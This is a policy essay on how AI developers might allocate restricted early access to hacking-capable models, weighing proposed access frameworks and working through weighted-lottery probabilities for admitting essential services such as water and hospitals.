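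These researchers lost some business, but their complaint is weak because the public wants companies to find their own flaws. A bank that merely falls behind a rival also has a weak complaint, because a developer may sell to one customer before another, and wanting to beat a competitor doesn't entitle a firm to the developer's help. The bank's depositors have a stronger complaint, because they may lose their savings if attackers get a similar model before the bank has searched its code for flaws. They had no part in the competition and probably don't know which AI model their bank uses.

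The two kinds of harm need different remedies. Only equal treatment removes a rival's disadvantage, but a small bank's customers can be safe even if the bank never gets the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better AI than attackers have, suggests giving priority to firms that monitor other organisations' systems for them, since one such firm can protect hundreds of customers. It also recommends matching the tool to the user. A small organisation's only IT administrator may need more help running ordinary security software than finding unknown flaws.

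*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organisations that lag behind in security, predicts that defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders because they control their own networks. But defenders need "adequate investment" to see everything that happens on those networks. A small town's water company may not have the money, and getting a model two months earlier would not provide it.

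### Investors, business customers and reviewers

Companies also show models before release to people who have nothing to defend. Investors want to decide whether to invest, business customers want to plan products, and reviewers want something to publish on launch day. Critics worry that people who want to be invited back will hold back criticism. That would require the company to base future invitations on what people publish, or at least require those people to believe that it does.

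METR admitted that its need for good relations with AI companies affected what it left out of its report, although it takes no money from them. This is the best evidence that the need for good relations can soften a review. A reviewer whose income depends on being among the first to publish probably has more to lose by offending a company than METR does. Social media posts accusing particular reviewers of being too kind are evidence only of what their critics think.

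Early reviews can mislead the public even if every reviewer is honest and the company never asks for praise. Suppose 100 people review AI models, and half of them will like a new one. The company gives early access to 20 who praised its last model, and 16 of them like this one too. On launch day, 80% of reviews will be favourable, when only 50% would have been if all 100 had been given access.

RUSI warns that people may come to treat early access as a mark of exclusivity, although tests before release are a limited guide to how useful a model will be in practice. The limits of these tests are another reason to discount early verdicts. A reviewer who has had a model for a few days can describe how it answered her questions, but she can't say whether a company could rely on it for a year.

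People who know what a company is about to release can also profit at the expense of investors who don't. In late May Anthropic announced that models of Mythos's class would reach all customers within weeks, shortly after indicating that it would take six to twelve months. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, then strongly favoured a release in July, according to CPO Magazine. An insider who knew the company's real plans could have bet against the market. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the temptation grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

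Previews for reviewers can also reveal faults before millions of people encounter them, and they give buyers something besides the company's advertising to read on the first day. A reviewer who is left out loses readers, which is a much smaller harm than a bank's exposure to attack, and the public can usually correct a flattering impression by waiting a week for other reviews. An early review is a more serious worry if it influences a decision that is harder to reverse, such as a large investment or a government's judgment that a model is safe to release.

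### When restriction protects those left out

Companies often answer all these objections by saying that restricting a dangerous model protects everyone, including the people they refuse. When the danger is hacking, this is true if the defenders given access fix software that the people refused also use, and the fixes reach those people before attackers get a comparable model.

The first condition held for widely used products. Glasswing's members make much of the world's common software, and Mosk found that they disclosed far more serious flaws. The volunteers and companies behind versions of Linux such as Debian and Ubuntu lacked the model but passed the benefit on, typically shipping a fix for a member's flaw within a day of its publication, as they had before the launch. Independent researchers who moved to other firms' code also helped a little. Mosk's estimates imply that the 981 who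 had previously worked mostly on members' code found about 28 more flaws a month in the code of other firms outside China, which together had been disclosing more than 3,000 a month.

It is harder to show that the repairs reached everyone. Mosk could observe when a company released a fix but not when customers installed it, and many are slow to do so. Until they do, publishing a flaw can leave them worse off by telling attackers where to look. The number of members' flaws with published attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures.

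Attackers do not seem to have taken much advantage of this. Of the flaws that members disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The share of flaws exploited fell by about two thirds, but that is because members disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed about the same. Mosk can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but the counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Any benefit may also take longer to appear, because many of the flaws attackers used that summer were probably ones they had found before the launch.

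The protection is also temporary. Mosk reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 and another leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag continued, attackers could expect a model like Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. After that, refusing access would mainly keep the ability from defenders, since attackers could get it elsewhere. ENISA's access in September therefore came late in the period when it was most useful. A leak shortens that period further, and unauthorized users were using Mythos Preview on its first day.

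Leicht points out another way the reply could fail. An intelligence agency that keeps security flaws secret for its own use would want to know which of them a new model can find. If it gets the model before the defenders do, it could use those flaws before they are fixed. Leicht offers this as a possible motive, without evidence that any agency has acted on it, but a government that delayed the defenders' access for this reason would make everyone else less safe.

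Holding a model back from everyone would favour nobody, but it would be fair only in the way that Broome's doctor is fair when she throws away the dose. If other developers are about to build similar models, nobody will have used the time before then to prepare. Holding back makes more sense if no competitor is close, or if a leak would do more harm than the defenders could prevent.

Those left out would not all prefer the same policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's systems contain 1,000 serious flaws, 800 of them in products made by Glasswing members. If the members fix half of their flaws before attackers catch up, the hospital is left with 600. If Anthropic had given the model to nobody, the hospital would still have all 1,000. It is better off with a restricted release than with none, even though it was refused access.

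A payment company that wrote most of its own software might have 1,000 flaws, only 100 of them in members' products. If a restricted release led to 50 of those being fixed, the company would still have 950. The risk that the model leaks could easily outweigh that small gain. The company could reasonably prefer that nobody had the model, unless Anthropic let the company use it to search its own code too.

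## Rules proposed for AI companies, tried on one pool of applicants

A payment company that is refused access to a model might accept the decision more easily if it could read the rule behind it. Since 2024, several people have proposed rules that AI companies could adopt before their next launch. Most cover eligibility in some detail but give little guidance on which qualified applicants should come first.

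### Writing the procedure down

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) made an early case for written rules. AI companies had begun to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. Kembery and Reed found that access decisions were still often ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for deciding whom to trust.

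They proposed that each company add a Responsible Access Policy. The company would test what a model can do under different kinds of access, assess the risks of different groups of users, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. It would summarise its decisions in a grid, with rows for governments, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the public, and columns for kinds of access, from a chat window to a full download of the model. Each cell would show whether there is strong evidence that access is safe and useful, the company needs more research, or the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. The company would also record what would change each decision, since refused applicants need that information most.

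The grid sorts groups, though, so it doesn't help an AI company choose between two members of the same group, such as a bank and a water company, which would probably both count as partners. An AI company can also rewrite its own policy, and Kembery and Reed themselves worry that a badly implemented policy could reduce support for legislation without improving any decisions.

Companies have since adopted part of the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for choosing the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, reasons to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic, and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve them. The policy also mentions "access controls for trusted users" who are exempt from some filters, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic decides whom to trust. For security work, Anthropic publishes its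 conditions on the pages of its verification programme. This partly meets a request by Kembery and colleagues, who argued in a companion paper that companies should publish their criteria for extending, withdrawing and refusing access.

### Five questions from Comcast's staff

In 2026 Aspen Digital published a proposal called Responsible Advanced Access, modelled on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. It would take decisions about early access to models that are good at hacking away from individual AI companies and put them under a public framework. The framework would have to answer five questions:

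- Who is eligible?
- What do participants have to do in return?
- In what order, and how quickly, does access widen?
- Who brings the different parties together?
- Who sets the rules, and what happens to those who break them?

Under the proposal, eligible organisations would mainly be those whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety. They would have to keep the model secure and share what they learned. Access would widen in phases, so that repairs could begin before more people had the model. Existing American bodies, such as a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications and the councils that represent critical industries, could do the coordinating. Operators that find flaws faster have to pay for repairs sooner, and the proposal suggests that governments may have to help.

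All four authors work for Comcast, the American cable and internet company. Comcast would probably qualify under their eligibility rule, and some of them have held posts in the bodies they suggest as coordinators. This doesn't make their argument wrong. They point out that no AI company knows all the technology that different industries depend on, and Project Glasswing's first members hardly covered power, water or health care. But large companies already have seats on these councils, while a volunteer who maintains a code library probably doesn't. If the councils chose who gets access, those most likely to receive it would be helping to write the rules. The proposal also doesn't determine who belongs in the first phase, which is the decision applicants care about most.

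### Three tiers of model

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting models into three tiers before considering applicants. The first tier, for learning, would contain deliberately limited models that anyone could download or use anonymously. The second, for research and development, would require users to register and identify themselves as models become more capable. The third would contain frontier models, which only vetted organisations could use, for approved purposes and with full records. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign the tiers.

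A model's tier is the highest that any of four measures gives it:

*T* = max(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*)

Each letter in the brackets is a tier from 1 to 3. *C* depends on the model's capability, *A* on how independently it acts, *D* on how much harm it could do in the field where people use it, and *S* on its declared purpose and how safely it has behaved. A simple model that runs the pumps at a water plant might get a 1 for capability but a 3 for its field, so it would belong in the third tier.

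This rule is cautious, but it could put even weak tools in the most restricted tier because they operate in water plants or hospitals. It would also end current public access to frontier models. Claude Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, so it would stay in the third tier, and its safeguards would affect only its conditions of use there. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway.

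R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* objects more broadly to tiers. The free-market think tank expects that "the little guy tends to lose" whether a company or a regulator decides who gets access, while attackers find capable models elsewhere. This is a strong argument against making defenders wait long, but it is weaker during the months when attackers have nothing comparable, because opening the model to everyone would immediately give it to attackers too. Tiers also don't help a developer choose among vetted organisations if it can't serve them all.

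### Keeping outside safety groups level with company staff

Other proposals concern the gap in model access between a company's employees and outsiders. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from summer 2026, argues that people working on AI safety outside the companies should prioritize keeping this gap small.

People who share this aim have suggested several ways to achieve it. The mildest is for each company to publish a policy on outsiders' access, which it could change only openly. Companies could also agree to give METR their best internal models to use in auditing their competitors, since each might be unwilling to do so alone. A third idea is to treat some outsiders almost as employees, giving them company laptops and access to internal models but no shares. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes work full-time in a bank's head office.

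The most radical suggestion is a law requiring companies to give the public access to every model their own staff can use. It would prevent a company from secretly developing AI far ahead of what anyone else has. But it would also end defenders' head start, because attackers would get each model on the same day they do.

A company with 5,000 staff that limited near-employees to 5% of that number could take in 250. They would probably have to sign strict confidentiality agreements, though, and could hardly work inside two rival companies at once. An evaluator might therefore get a better model and lose the freedom to publish its findings or compare companies. A published policy avoids this, but it has to define who counts as a safety group, and two reviewers would apply a test like "organisations trying to make the future go well" differently. A company may then choose criteria that are easy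 to defend in public, such as size and reputation, and leave out small groups with unusual ideas.

### What carries over from drugs

Drug companies have decades of experience with written criteria, and some of it applies directly to AI. In both fields, the supplier makes most of the decisions, often before any regulator sees a request, and people who don't know how to apply never appear in the figures. People in either field can also be awarded access but not end up using it, as happened to most winners of the Pittsburgh antibody lottery.

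But appeals are more useful in AI than in medicine, because a mistaken refusal is easier to correct. Organisations don't use up a model, so an AI company can usually admit an applicant it wrongly refused without taking access from anyone else. A hospital that wrongly refused someone the last dose of a drug could correct the mistake only by taking the drug from another patient.

The risks also fall on different people. A dying patient who takes an unapproved drug mostly endangers herself, and she can consent to the risk, so the FDA can reasonably allow greater risks when the disease is worse. If a hospital loses control of a model that is good at hacking, it endangers strangers who never agreed to the risk, and the hospital's need for the model does not make them any safer. An applicant's need is a good reason to help it meet the safety standard, but not to lower the standard.

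AI companies mostly choose among organisations, which matter because of the people who depend on them, whereas drug lotteries choose among patients whose own lives are at stake. Suppose a company has one place and tosses a coin between a firm that protects 10,000 people and one that protects 10 million. Everyone has the same chance of protection, but half the time the result leaves 9,990,000 more people unprotected than necessary, so even Broome would not hold a lottery here.

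Giving one defender access can protect millions of people in this way, whereas a course of remdesivir mainly helps the patient who takes it. Doctors have good reason to be wary of ranking patients by their usefulness to others, as the Seattle dialysis committee did. But ranking a water company above a clothing retailer doesn't imply that anyone's life is worth less, so an AI company can give much more weight to benefiting others than doctors can.

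Organisations, unlike patients, can also enter a lottery several times under different names. In an equal draw for five places among 20 applicants, each has a 25% chance. If one of them applied through five subsidiaries instead, there would be 24 entries, and its chance of winning at least one place would be about 73%. Any lottery for organisations therefore needs a rule limiting each corporate group to one entry.

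### Twenty applicants for five places

In this invented example, a developer has enough staff to set up secure access for five organisations this month, and 20 applicants pass its safety check. Four of them protect essential services: a hospital group, a water company, an electricity network and an ambulance service. The other 16 are banks, retailers and software firms.

If the developer chooses by *greatest benefit*, it estimates how many people each applicant would protect. The four essential services rank highest and all get access. The fifth place goes to the highest of the other 16, perhaps a payroll company that would protect an estimated 2.1 million people, just ahead of a bank with 2 million. If either estimate could be wrong by half, that difference doesn't show which company would protect more people. The bank would also miss out at every later launch as long as the developer used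 the same ranking.

Under *first come, first served*, five firms whose staff follow the developer's announcements apply within an hour. The water company needs its board's approval and applies nine days later. The other three essential services are nearly as slow, so none of the four gets access.

An *equal lottery* gives every applicant 5 chances in 20, or 25%. On average, one of the four essential services wins a place. But the chance that all five places go to other applicants is

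16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 ≈ 28%

### Drawing with double weight

The developer could instead give each essential service two entries and everyone else one, which makes 8 + 16 = 24 entries. It would draw one entry at a time and remove all of the winner's entries before the next draw, so nobody could win twice.

In the first draw, the chance that the place goes to an essential service is 8/24, or one third. The second draw depends on the first. If an essential service won, 22 entries remain, six of which belong to essential services. If another applicant won, 23 remain, eight of which belong to essential services. The chance for the second place is therefore

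(1/3 × 6/22) + (2/3 × 8/23) ≈ 0.323

In general, once the developer has filled *k* places, *j* of them with essential services, the chance that the next one goes to an essential service is

(8 − 2*j*) / (24 − *k* − *j*)

Averaging over the possible values of *j* at each stage gives these chances:

| Place | Chance that an essential service gets it |
|---|---|
| First | 33.3% |
| Second | 32.3% |
| Third | 31.2% |
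| Fourth | 30.0% |
| Fifth | 28.8% |

These add up to about 1.56 places, so each of the four essential services has a chance of about 39%. The other 16 applicants share the remaining 3.44 places, so each has a chance of about 22%. Doubling the weight doesn't quite double the chance, because an applicant with two entries can win only once. This method always fills exactly five places. If the developer had instead doubled the 25% chance directly and drawn separately for each applicant, much as the Pittsburgh hospitals did, it would have awarded six places on average, one more than it had.

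The weighted draw still has about a 10% chance of leaving out all four essential services. The developer can avoid that by reserving one place for them. It first draws one of the four services for the reserved place, then fills the remaining four places by an equal-chance draw among the other 19 applicants. Each essential service has a 1/4 + (3/4 × 4/19), or about 41%, chance of getting a place, and every other applicant has a 4/19, or about 21%, chance.

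| Rule | Each essential service | Each other applicant | No essential service gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest benefit | 100% | One of the 16 | 0% |
| First come, first served | None gets in | The first five | Certain in this example |
| Equal lottery | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Double weight | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| One reserved place | 41% | 21% | 0% |

Reserving a place gives almost the same individual chances as double weight, is easier to explain, and rules out the worst result. It is the better choice here unless the developer doubts that the four matter more.

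If the developer is confident that the four protect many times as many people as the others, it should admit all four and draw lots only for the fifth place, which would give each of the others a chance of about 6%. A lottery is more useful when the estimates are too close or too uncertain to rank applicants, or when ten essential services want five places.

Any such rule depends on who counts as an essential service. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, warn that the American definition of critical infrastructure is so broad that it includes shopping malls. Among civilian organisations, they would prioritise energy, water, transport and communications, and consider how long a service would take to recover from an attack. If a looser definition let ten of the 20 applicants claim double weight, the chance for each of the original four would fall from 39% to about 32%. Ee and Kraprayoon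 also describe the option of favouring cloud and security companies that already serve many customers. One of the other 16 applicants might be such a company, and a label based only on industry would not show this.

If the developer can set up five more organisations every two weeks, all 20 will have access after six weeks. The draw should then decide only the order in which they get it, as it did for Betaseron. While organisations wait, the developer could run the model on their code and send them the results.

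### What the other safeguards cost

Outside evaluators should not compete in this draw. They have no customers to protect, so a ranking by benefit would put them last, although their findings can protect everyone who uses the model. The developer could keep two extra places for them and choose them by expertise and independence, as Anthropic does for the reviewers of its risk reports. This adds a safety risk because evaluators often need versions with reduced safeguards. Hurel and colleagues list stolen login details and access that continues for too long among the risks. Evaluators have had between less than a week and more than 20 working days with a model before release, so waiting for their results could delay the defenders by a month. The developer could admit both groups at once, but the defenders would then be using a model that nobody outside the company had yet checked for faults.

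Publishing reasons means giving up some secrecy. In the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, one participant worried that naming an organisation with special access would make it a target for hackers and spies, and would lead others to demand the same treatment. Another replied that companies can refuse extra requests with very little effort. The danger from hackers is more serious, but it doesn't arise when a developer publishes criteria and totals without naming anyone. A lottery also makes individual explanations short. The developer can tell a retailer that it qualified, had one entry and came eleventh. The developer could also let applicants check that nobody rigged the draw by numbering the entries in advance and taking the random number from a public source, such as a state lottery held after applications close.

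Appeals take up reviewers' time, so they should cover mistakes of fact, such as wrongly failing an applicant on a safety check or classing a water company as a retailer, but not bad luck in the draw. CompAC's experience suggests that a review need take only days, and the winners could start work during the appeals. Being misclassified lowered the water company's chance of a place by 17 percentage points, so a guaranteed place would give it more than it lost and encourage weak appeals. Two entries in the next draw would be fairer, if that draw comes soon. Appeals also carry a safety risk, as retries of an identity check do, so the reviewer should ask for new evidence.

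Setting an end date for restricted access poses the most serious safety risk. The date may arrive before the developer's safeguards are ready or before users have installed the fixes, and attackers can plan for it. But a restriction without an end date can outlast its purpose, since downloadable models have lagged behind the frontier by only about eight months, by Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate. The developer could commit that, six months after launch, it will either open access or publish its reasons for continuing the restriction. Attackers would know the date but couldn't count on access opening then.

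Each winner also needs to know when its access will end. Kembery and Reed warn that withdrawing access can harm those who depend on it, so a hospital halfway through a repair needs notice. A very short term can be worthless. If Lavinda had won only 30 days of access, she would have spent more than half of it waiting for her university's permission.

### When there is no time for a draw

The delay in drawing five names comes from waiting for slow organisations to apply and then checking them, since a computer can do the draw itself in less than a second. Suppose the developer accepts applications for two weeks. If it expects attackers to have a comparable model in 26 weeks, the wait uses up about 8% of the defenders' head start, which is a reasonable delay to give the water company's board time to meet. If it expects them to have one in four weeks, the wait uses up half.

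Urgency justifies skipping the lottery when serious harm is likely before the draw can be held and a particular applicant can prevent it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a common make of water pump, the firm that writes the pump's software should get access that day rather than a 39% chance in the lottery. An article in War on the Rocks similarly recommends "emergency onboarding" for qualified defenders in a major incident.

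The safety check should remain even then, because a leak during an attack could make the attack worse. The developer can save time by checking likely emergency recipients in advance, which would also avoid a last-minute rush like the one Xen's team faced. If the pump firm hasn't passed a check, the developer's own staff can run the model on the firm's code and send it the fix without giving it access to the model.

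A developer that wants to favour a customer can call almost any launch urgent, so the emergency exception needs limits. The developer could end emergency access after 30 days unless the organisation qualifies in the ordinary way by then. Once the flaws are fixed and the explanation can no longer help an attacker, it could also publish how many organisations it admitted without a draw and what kind of emergency justified each case.
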